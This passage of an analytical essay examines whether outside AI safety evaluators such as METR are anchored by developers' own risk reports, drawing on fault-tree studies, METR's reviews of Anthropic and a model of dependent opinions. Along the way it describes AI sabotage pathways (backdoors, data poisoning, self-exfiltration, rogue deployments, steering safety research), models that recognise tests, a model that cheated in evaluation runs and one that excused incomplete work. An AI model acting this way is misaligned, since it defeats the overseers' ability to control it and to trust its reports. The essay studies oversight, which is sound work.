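or 16 per cent. The evaluator was right about every pathway she examined and still put the total at half its true value. Hiding the developer's numbers from her would have made no difference.

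### The car that would not start

Engineers use a fault tree to work out how a system could fail. They put the failure at the top, draw the main categories of cause as branches below it, and divide each branch into particular faults. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when some branches are missing.

The researchers' tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches: a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". One group saw the whole tree and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups made the same estimates from a tree with three of the branches removed, and the researchers did not mention the removal.

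Someone whose tree has no ignition branch should count ignition failures under "all other problems". The right size for that category is therefore the total that the group with the whole tree gave to "all other problems" and the three branches missing from the shorter tree.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other", whole tree | "All other" expected after removal | "All other" actually given |
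|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Non-experts | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

In the first row, the three missing branches accounted for 39 of every 100 failures, but "all other problems" grew by only about 6. People assigned nearly all the rest to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43.

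The mechanics' "all other" category took in about 41 per cent of the missing failures, compared with 16 per cent for non-experts who saw the same tree. The mechanics repaired ignition systems for a living, so they must have known about the missing causes. They must have failed to count more of them because nothing on the page reminded them to.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the fault tree made little difference, but that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. A developer that splits one danger into three pathways and leaves another whole could therefore make the first look larger without giving any misleading numbers.

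The table compares one group's estimates with another's, not with real breakdown records. Seeing "mischief" on a list may make people overestimate it, in which case the group with the whole tree was wrong too. The experiment shows that how someone divides up a problem changes other people's estimates, but not which division gives the best ones. Participants also gave quick estimates, whereas safety evaluators have days or weeks to consider what is missing.

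Whether extra time would help depends on why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) considered three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and assign it to a listed branch, such as counting a bad ignition switch as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

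An evaluator reading a risk report could have any of these problems. Trusting the list is partly reasonable, because a company with a large safety staff has probably thought of the main dangers. If the problem is availability, more time with the report may not help much, and the evaluator would do better to write her own list before opening it. If the problem is ambiguity, each pathway needs a tighter definition.

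### Anthropic's nine pathways

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined this as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic divided this risk into nine pathways, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists.

Two pathways concern safety research, where a model could put too little effort into all of its work or sabotage particular projects. Two concern later models, which it could help by planting backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. A model could also leak information to damage the company, copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, or keep running inside the company without permission. The last two pathways are sabotaging research at other large AI developers and decisions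 in major governments.

METR reviewed the same nine pathways. In a table, it graded the quality of Anthropic's reasoning and information on each one, and it agreed with Anthropic every time. Another row covers the claim that low risk on all nine pathways means low sabotage risk overall. METR agreed with that too and gave it the best grade for reasoning, but published no separate argument that the list of pathways is complete.

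That row matters as much as the other nine together, because if the list lacks an important pathway, METR could judge all nine correctly and still get the total wrong. This is also the kind of judgement that the mechanics made badly.

In this case an omission from the list would probably have done little harm. Anthropic also made the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan is unlikely to succeed at an unlisted pathway either. But this protection weakens as models improve, so the completeness of the list will matter much more.

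METR did find a danger that the list underweighted. Anthropic had assessed the two safety-research pathways largely by asking how a model might spoil the *execution* of research, such as by slowing down an experiment or writing faulty code. METR thought this neglected "steering", meaning influence over what a team decides to work on. For example, a model could write perfect code for a safety team but persuade it to spend six months on a method that will never work, and inspecting the code would not reveal the problem. METR considered steering similarly important to execution, but called the omission minor because it did not think that correcting it would change the overall conclusion.

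METR also objected, more seriously, that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take. The omission mattered most for targeted sabotage of safety research and for poisoned training data. METR pointed out that current systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage if the company had taken no precautions.

Both criticisms are good, and they show that an evaluator working from a developer's list can still think beyond it. But they improve the descriptions of pathways Anthropic had already named and don't add a tenth pathway. METR also raised its own questions in a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, but most concerned the model's training, its visible reasoning and METR's access, not further routes to harm.

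Nobody can tell whether METR would have drawn up a different list if it had not read Anthropic's first, because METR published no list that it had made beforehand. A few METR staff had also commented informally on earlier drafts, so the version METR reviewed may already have included some of their ideas.

A year later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August still listed specific pathways, but it addressed whether the list was complete under a separate heading, "Claim 7: Threat modeling is sufficient". This is an improvement, because a reviewer who thinks something is missing now has a numbered claim to dispute. Previously, the list was only a way of organising the document. The claim gets about two pages, compared with nine for the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Page counts are a crude measure, but it is hard to rule out dangers that nobody has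 named in two pages.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. To find a danger missing from Anthropic's list, they would have had to think of it themselves while looking at that list.

### Checking claims or investigating

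In late September 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that developers' existing safety claims were not good enough to verify. Five days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a design in which outside evaluators use their new access to AI companies to verify or falsify developers' safety claims.

The case for checking claims is strong. A company that has to state exactly why its model is safe can be publicly proven wrong. A single transcript can disprove the claim that no model has ever tried to undermine the company's controls, and outsiders learn something if the company refuses to make that claim. The burden of proof also stays with the company, which has the data and the staff. An outside team with a few months could not reconstruct everything the company knows, but it may well be able to find the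 weakest premise in an argument. Apollo Research says that many of its principles come from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

The evaluator can also write the claims it checks, as Apollo Research did in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo defines subversion as a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. It argues that a company must be able to make four claims to continue safely: training did not reward subversion, strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and the company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

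Apollo Research is now applying this at OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months on four areas, which match the four claims. OpenAI will supply much of the evidence, but because it did not invent the questions, there is much less reason to worry about the developer's framing, at least on this one danger. The claims don't cover an AI agent that deletes a customer's records while honestly trying to finish its job, because such an agent isn't subverting anyone.

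Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes two objections to building outside evaluation around verification. One is that companies' claims about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human control, are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Anthropic's 2025 conclusion that sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible" is an example, since it is hard to name an observation that would have disproved it. Apollo's claims are more precise, although "strong evaluations suggest" still leaves a company considerable room to interpret it.

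Her other objection is that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. This is harder to answer, because more precise wording doesn't help with a danger that no claim mentions. An evaluator could check every claim perfectly and still not examine the dangers the claims leave out.

Cotra wants outsiders to produce evidence instead. They would come up with hypotheses about risk, work out what would show each one to be true or false, and find creative ways to test them, as scientists do. They would then publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers could form their own views without trusting the evaluator's judgement, and outside scientists could tell which evaluators were doing good work. Cotra thinks these scientists would bring a fresh perspective and different incentives, since a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less than company employees do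 from moving fast. The fresh perspective is probably more valuable than the different incentives when a list of dangers has gaps, because these scientists may notice a danger that the company and its usual evaluators have missed.

An open investigation has weaknesses too. It has no natural end, and finding nothing means little unless readers know where and how hard the investigators looked. The investigators also have blind spots, and if they have spent the previous week reading the developer's system card, their hypotheses may be similar to the developer's.

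Publishing the evidence can also be difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is close to what Cotra has in mind. It investigates a single question, how much AI is speeding up AI research at one company. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement on much of what mattered, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid.

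METR used both approaches. On the same day, it also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used the same access to check the company's own argument on the same subject. This seems sensible because the investigation can turn up facts that the company's argument left out, and the reviewers can judge whether those facts weaken it. It would work best if the investigators settled their hypotheses before the reviewers studied the company's argument, which is difficult when they are the same people.

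### Means, motive and opportunity

METR had tried its own structure earlier in 2026, in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It examined whether AI agents inside the four companies covered could set up a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without anyone's approval or knowledge. METR grouped the evidence under *means* (the harmful actions agents could take), *motive* (whether they might attempt them) and *opportunity* (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

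Nobody can be certain that a list of nine routes is complete, but an agent needs means, motive and opportunity to deliberately start a rogue deployment by any route. An evaluator who can firmly rule out one of the three therefore also rules out routes she never thought of. METR could not rule out any of them for small rogue deployments. It found that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three, but lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against attempts to stop it.

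METR also assessed companies from 16 February to 16 March, instead of assessing one model at its release. The assessment therefore included unreleased models that the companies were using internally, which a system card for a public launch could easily leave out.

However, METR's question was in one respect narrower than Anthropic's. A persistent rogue deployment inside the company is only one of Anthropic's nine pathways, and a model copying itself out of the company is closely related. A model that quietly does bad safety research in its authorized job isn't a rogue deployment. An evaluator who used only METR's structure would therefore have missed most of what the sabotage report covers, while one who used only Anthropic's list might have missed any dangers Anthropic forgot. Evaluators who choose their own questions don't depend on the developer's, but they can still overlook dangers.

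The companies also influenced the report without writing its questions. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR says its need for good working relationships affected both this design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The report is therefore little help to a reader who wants to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since few readers would have noticed the missing comparison themselves.

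Outside organisations don't agree on the right list either. METR now recommends assessing alignment (whether a company's models have harmful tendencies that training may have hidden), control (whether its agents could get away with serious harm) and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends starting with at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. GovAI's minimum list doesn't include research acceleration, which is one of METR's three areas.

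These differences are helpful because one organisation's list can expose a gap in another's. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to let them report where their conclusions differ. But METR, GovAI and Apollo all concentrate on what AI systems might do inside the companies that build them. Their combined lists would still include very little on, for example, chatbots that harm vulnerable users.

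### Reviewing the developer's own tests

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking a third approach at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce wants to know how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

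Starting with the developer's tests makes sense because many safety conclusions depend on them. If OpenAI's test for deception misses most deception, every safety conclusion that relies on it is weaker than it looks, for this model and for later ones. An outsider who finds the flaw may improve dozens of future assessments, while a separate investigation of a single model would leave the faulty test in use.

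A reviewer of existing tests may not notice that a test is missing. The agreement gives Transluce some protection against this. Transluce will review the scope of the tests as well as their quality, and can run some of its own tools and evaluations. It will also see many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. These may be the best protection, because they can include strange behavior that nobody had written a test for.

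OpenAI still controls much of what Transluce can look at. Transluce's staff will see "select" evaluations and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee that oversees safety at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, even if those models show the most worrying behaviour.

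Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could learn nearly as much from the refusals as from the findings, because they will see where the evaluators wanted to look but could not.

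## What METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five rounds of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Each time, METR's staff read Anthropic's conclusion before writing their own, and agreed that the risk was low or very low. These reviews are the best public record of evaluators who saw the developer's conclusion first, because METR published dates, listed its objections individually and twice released separate reviews of a report before and after Anthropic revised it.

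| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk very low, not negligible | Agreed | Some claims about the model's reasoning may be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk very low, not negligible | Agreed | Tests may have missed bad behaviour, and little evidence limits what the model can do |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research very low | Agreed | The report's evidence is inadequate |
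| October 2026 | Misalignment risk low | Agreed | Doubts about methodology |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research low | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

### The pilot report

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of its pilot report on sabotage, including the passages it planned to redact. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Shortly after sharing the draft, Anthropic sent METR a draft of its Alignment Stress-Testing team's internal review of the report. Around the same time it allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.

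METR began its review with Anthropic's own safety conclusions in hand, and soon had an internal Anthropic review as well. Its published review does not separate the problems METR found itself from any it first saw in the internal review. When both reviews raise the same objection, readers can't tell whether two teams noticed it independently or only one did.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and then followed up on five topics. One follow-up led to an important correction. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. Such pressure can make the text a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report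 and later published information about the issue in another model's system card.

METR deserves credit for asking again after receiving a reassuring answer. But the second answer also came from Anthropic's staff, and METR had no records of its own to compare it with. METR also said that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the growth in effective computing power between models, another of the five topics.

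An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The version METR published on 28 October, which covers the draft Anthropic sent two days earlier, lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The drop from 23 to 12 understates the change because some of the 12 were new.

The counts don't show that Anthropic talked METR out of half its objections. The number would also fall if Anthropic corrected the problems METR found, however independent METR was. Evidence of anchoring would be objections that METR dropped even though Anthropic had neither changed the report nor given a good answer. Outsiders can't look for such objections in the 2025 review because METR published only the counts from its earlier version.

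### Two reviews of one report

METR made this much easier to check the next time. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then published two reviews, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one covering the February version and the other the March version. METR recommended that readers use the February review because it describes the report as METR first received it.

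METR calls the differences between its two reviews "mostly subtractive". It removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one it had already marked as settled. By a count of the issues listed in each document, significant issues fell from 8 to 6 and minor issues from 15 to 9. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR gave the same overall verdict in both reviews, "very low but not negligible", which was also Anthropic's wording.

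Both of the significant issues that disappeared concerned gaps in the written argument. METR had objected that Anthropic focused mainly on one stage of training as a source of dangerous goals, and that it had not stated clearly enough what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. A company can fix problems like these by rewriting a few pages. METR's main objection remained after the revision. It thought Anthropic's tests could have missed serious misbehaviour, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested. Some of METR's evidence for this came from outside Anthropic, including its own tests, in which it found 19 runs where Opus 4.6 had cheated and 5 where its predecessor had. METR warns that it did not check the two models in the same way.

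A reviewer responding to the revisions would behave roughly like this. But METR attached many of its issues to a particular sentence in the report, so Anthropic could remove some of them by rewording or deleting the sentence. For example, METR withdrew one minor issue but kept the observation it had used to support it, about how Opus 4.6 makes excuses for incomplete work, in its own list of the model's misbehaviour. The issue count fell by one even though METR's opinion of the model apparently did not change.

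In the February review, METR also lists three issues that it dropped after private correspondence with Anthropic, and a fourth that it reduced from significant to minor. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to take part in AI safety research. METR wanted more analysis of the cause before treating this as good evidence. Anthropic explained it privately, and METR was satisfied.

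The explanation may have been excellent, but readers cannot see what changed METR's mind. In these cases METR changed its mind while the report stayed the same, so they are where one would look for anchoring. METR deserves some credit for marking them, because it could have left the issues out and nobody would have known.

At least one private exchange made METR more suspicious of Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. An evaluator looking only for reasons to agree would probably not have drawn that second conclusion.

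When METR compared the new report with the 2025 one, it noticed that Anthropic had left out the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. Anthropic had also cut its list of risk pathways from nine to eight by removing leaks that damage the company. METR raised no issue about the missing pathway and agreed that low risk on all eight meant low risk overall, as it had with the nine. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the cut, but an evaluator with its own list would have had to say whether leaks still belonged on it.

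### Sixteen employees

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate its research was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

Five of them had originally answered differently. Three had said it was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, and METR wrote in March that they had all then changed their answers. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

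METR's account was wrong about one of the five. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, includes Anthropic's correction that this person had never directly answered no to the question. Anthropic had counted the person as a "no" because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. In March, METR had apparently repeated Anthropic's mistake because it had no other source for what the employees thought.

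The survey's lowest answer option was also too broad. It was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 per cent. Even if all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model met the threshold, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in any number.

Anthropic had also told staff at the top of the survey that the survey was a main input into deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording "might anchor employees" towards understating what the model could do. A reader might have the same concern about METR, whose staff also learned what Anthropic expected before giving their own view.

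Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. It said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That is believable, but if several people misunderstood the question in a way that made the risk look higher, some of the other 11 may have misunderstood it in a way that made the risk look lower. Checking only the alarming answers would make the results more reassuring even if both mistakes were equally common. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

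### Rejecting the evidence and accepting the conclusion

The May review took longer than the March one. Anthropic sent METR a private supplement on 6 March. METR replied with a list of disagreements on 25 March, sent a full draft on 14 April, and finished two versions on 27 April.

METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. Based on that evidence alone, METR wrote, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. It still agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

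METR rejected Anthropic's reasons. This counts against the simplest form of anchoring, in which an evaluator accepts a developer's reasons because it has already accepted the conclusion. But an evaluator who expects a conclusion to be right could still reject one argument for it and then find another, as selective search would predict.

METR's replacement evidence is of mixed quality. Its measurements of the length of tasks Opus 4.6 could complete protect fairly well against selective search, because METR had not collected them for this review. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, since a company automating its own research might well keep quiet about it. Neither could have justified releasing the model, because both arrived after the release.

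METR also challenged the question Anthropic had asked. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not *fully* automate research. METR replied that AI systems could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that this could speed up AI progress enormously. It said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. An evaluator that had adopted Anthropic's framing would not have made this objection, which became much more important later in the year.

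METR wrote the updated version of its May review to reflect changes it *expected* Anthropic to make, including a correction to the miscounted survey answer. It removed one significant and one minor issue on that basis, and again advised readers to use the original. That advice was right, because anyone who read only the main text of the updated review would think Anthropic had presented its survey accurately from the start.

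### The August 2026 report

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

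Anthropic had raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", and METR had raised its estimate too. That alone isn't evidence of anchoring, because Anthropic had built more capable models since February, which gave both organisations the same good reason to raise their estimates.

METR had far more access for its November review of the section on automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it worked with Anthropic's private data from 12 August to 29 October, received test scores for unreleased models and training measurements, and spent time with researchers who could explain them. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for how much AI is accelerating research.

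This looks like METR's boldest disagreement to someone who has read only Anthropic's public report. According to Brinsa, that report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

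METR's "plausible" was therefore much closer to what Anthropic had written privately than to what it had said publicly. METR usefully told the public about the doubt, but this is not good evidence that METR had reached a conclusion Anthropic hadn't. Anyone measuring how often evaluators disagree with developers would first need to find out which version of the developer's conclusion the evaluators had read.

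### Three explanations for the agreement

METR agreed with Anthropic five times, possibly because Anthropic's conclusions influenced its judgement, because the two relied on the same evidence, or because the risk really was low. More than one of these explanations is probably true.

Shared evidence is the easiest to establish. METR's mistake about the survey came from Anthropic's account of it, and the 1.97 came from Anthropic's figures. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and background about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its staff. METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. If Anthropic's scores were wrong, METR's assessment would probably have been wrong in the same direction, even if METR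 had never seen Anthropic's conclusions.

The case that the risk really was low is strongest for the 2025 report. Opus 4 struggled with long, complicated tasks, and an evaluator who had only used the model might well have reached the same verdict. The case gets weaker with each later model. In 2025 METR considered most of the evidence sufficient. In March 2026 it complained that Anthropic had provided very limited evidence on the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do alone, and in May it found the evidence for the conclusion inadequate.

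None of these models caused a catastrophe, but that adds little evidence that the risk was low. Even if each of three models had carried a 5 per cent chance of causing one, which most people would not call low, there would have been an 86 per cent chance of seeing none.

Anchoring is harder to test. METR's verdict stayed almost the same while its criticism of the supporting arguments became more serious. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a rise in risk from tiny to small, since "low" covers a wide range.

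METR's severity grades cannot show whether its reviewers stayed independent, because the grades depend on the reviewers' verdict. METR defines a critical issue as one severe enough to threaten its agreement with the report's key conclusion, and it did not use that grade in any of its reviews from October 2025 to May 2026. A reviewer who has decided that the risk is low will naturally find that no issue is critical. In May, METR said that it would have called some issues critical if it had not had outside evidence. The flaws in Anthropic's report would have been the same, but METR would have been less sure of the conclusion.

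Repeated agreement is also only weak evidence that an evaluator has been anchored. Suppose that when the risk really is low, an unanchored evaluator agrees 90 per cent of the time and an anchored one agrees 98 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented but not unreasonable. If the reviews were independent of each other, the unanchored evaluator would agree five times in a row with probability $0.9^5\approx0.59$, and the anchored one with probability $0.98^5\approx0.90$. After five agreements, a reader who initially thought the two equally likely should be only about 60 per cent confident that the evaluator was anchored.

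A review that disagreed with Anthropic might also never have been published, because Anthropic had the right to veto METR's March, May and October 2026 reviews. There is no sign that it used this right, and it let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so a veto of either would have been noticeable. METR said in March that it wanted future agreements to let Anthropic redact sensitive information but not block a whole review.

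### The missing judgement

The formula for the anchoring index explains why even a very detailed account of these reviews cannot settle how much Anthropic's conclusions influenced METR. Let $a$ be Anthropic's estimate of a risk, $J$ METR's published estimate, and $x$ the estimate METR would have made without knowing $a$. Then

$$J-a=(1-w)(x-a).$$

If METR and Anthropic agree exactly, the left side is zero. Either METR would have agreed anyway ($x=a$) or it copied Anthropic's answer ($w=1$), and a reader can't tell which from $J$ and $a$.

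Partial disagreement does not help much in estimating $w$. Suppose Anthropic put a risk at 1 per cent and METR put it at 2 per cent. If METR would have said 3 per cent on its own, $w$ is 0.5. If it would have said 11 per cent, $w$ is 0.9, and seeing Anthropic's report has greatly weakened a serious warning. METR also gives its verdicts in words, not percentages, so a reader would struggle even to distinguish these cases from full agreement.

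METR's original reviews record what it thought before Anthropic revised the report. They are a useful but partial substitute for the missing $x$, what METR thought before it saw Anthropic's conclusions, because METR wrote them after reading Anthropic's argument and, for both spring reviews, after weeks of correspondence about it.

A judgement from before the review would be useful only if it were made at the right time. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. After its investigation, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's private estimate of a closely related quantity, the speed-up from AI, was just below 2. For example, if METR's staff had first expected 1.2,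 the formula would give a $w$ of about 1, as though they had copied Anthropic's estimate.

That would be unfair to METR, which had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and presumably learned a lot from them. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Knowing that Anthropic's answer was just below 2 could easily have affected which interpretation seemed most natural. To find out whether it did, METR's staff would have had to record their own estimate after studying the data but before seeing Anthropic's estimate.

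## How much a dependent second opinion is worth

Nobody can calculate $w$ for METR's reviews, but a small model can show how much a review is worth to its readers at any given $w$.

Suppose a developer and an external evaluator estimate the same risk. Call the developer's estimate $D$, and let $E$ be the estimate the evaluator would have made without knowing $D$. Both are right on average, and their errors are unrelated and have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. As in the earlier weighted average, the evaluator sees $D$ and reports

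$$R = wD+(1-w)E.$$

A reader who takes $D$ and $R$ for two separate opinions will probably average them. We can measure what that average is worth by asking how many independent opinions it represents. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources carry as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Here that number is two if the evaluator ignored the developer's conclusion and one if she copied it.

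Substituting for $R$ gives the average in terms of the two original estimates:

$$\frac{D+R}{2}=\frac{1+w}{2}D+\frac{1-w}{2}E.$$

Since the errors in $D$ and $E$ are unrelated, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(1+w)^2+(1-w)^2}{4}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+w^2}{2}.$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so $D$ and $R$ together are worth

$$n=\frac{2}{1+w^2}$$

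independent assessors. At $w=0.36$, the value from the wheel-of-fortune experiment, that is 1.77. At $w=0.8$ it is 1.22. Moderate anchoring therefore does less damage than one might expect, but strong anchoring destroys most of the value of the second opinion.

The reader can also ignore the developer's estimate and use the evaluator's report alone, which is worth $1/(w^2+(1-w)^2)$ assessors.

| $w$ | Average of $D$ and $R$ is worth | $R$ alone is worth | Disagreement still visible |
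|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.36 | 1.77 | 1.85 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

When $w$ is above one third, using the evaluator's report alone is better than averaging it with $D$. Averaging counts much of $D$ twice, as the minister did with the developer's 4 per cent.

A reader who thinks $D$ and $R$ are independent will also be too confident. At $w=0.8$, averaging them reduces the error variance by only 18 per cent, not the 50 per cent that reader would expect. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes the same problem in networks of estimators that exchange results, where an estimate can return to its source as part of another estimate and be counted again.

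### Agreement that means less

Anchoring also shrinks the visible disagreement to $1-w$ of its true size, as the previous section's formula implies. At $w=0.8$, a 20-point disagreement appears in public as a 4-point one.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the evaluator says she agrees whenever her estimate is within 3 points of the developer's. She will agree 33 per cent of the time if $w=0$, 49 per cent if $w=0.36$, and 97 per cent if $w=0.8$. In the last case, the reader learns almost nothing from her agreement, because she would have agreed with nearly any estimate the developer was likely to give.

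Correlated errors are also a problem for larger panels. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. When their errors are independent, at least two advisers take each side on 95 per cent of questions. With a correlation of 0.5 built into the simulation, that falls to 63 per cent, and the chance that all 14 are wrong rises from about 1 in 20 million to 1.5 per cent.

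The agreement may mislead the evaluator too. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, asked students to guess the years of 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company. In one experiment, 44 students saw an earlier participant's guess before making their own, and another 44 saw it afterwards. Everyone then judged how likely the true year was to lie in an interval around the earlier participant's guess.

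By that point both groups had the same information. The students who had seen the guess first put the chance that the interval contained the right year at 54.4 per cent on average, against 48.8 per cent for the others. The interval contained the right year for only 15 of the 100 events. The extra confidence was modest but unjustified. Seeing the guess had pulled the students' own answers towards it, and they then took the closeness of the two answers as a sign that the guess was good.

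Readers can't be relied on to correct for shared sources, even when they know that several opinions come from one. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave people invented news articles about Japan's economy, four optimistic and one pessimistic. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts for one group and the same expert for another. A third group read only one article on each side.

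Reading four articles instead of one made people 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when each article cited a different expert, and 13 points more confident when all four cited the same expert. Most participants could identify the experts afterwards, so they had noticed the repetition but failed to discount it. The result was much the same when the articles were essays by students with no expertise, which suggests that people weren't just assuming four journalists had each vetted the expert. A minister reading a system card and three reviews based on it could easily make the same mistake.

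### Recovering the evaluator's own estimate

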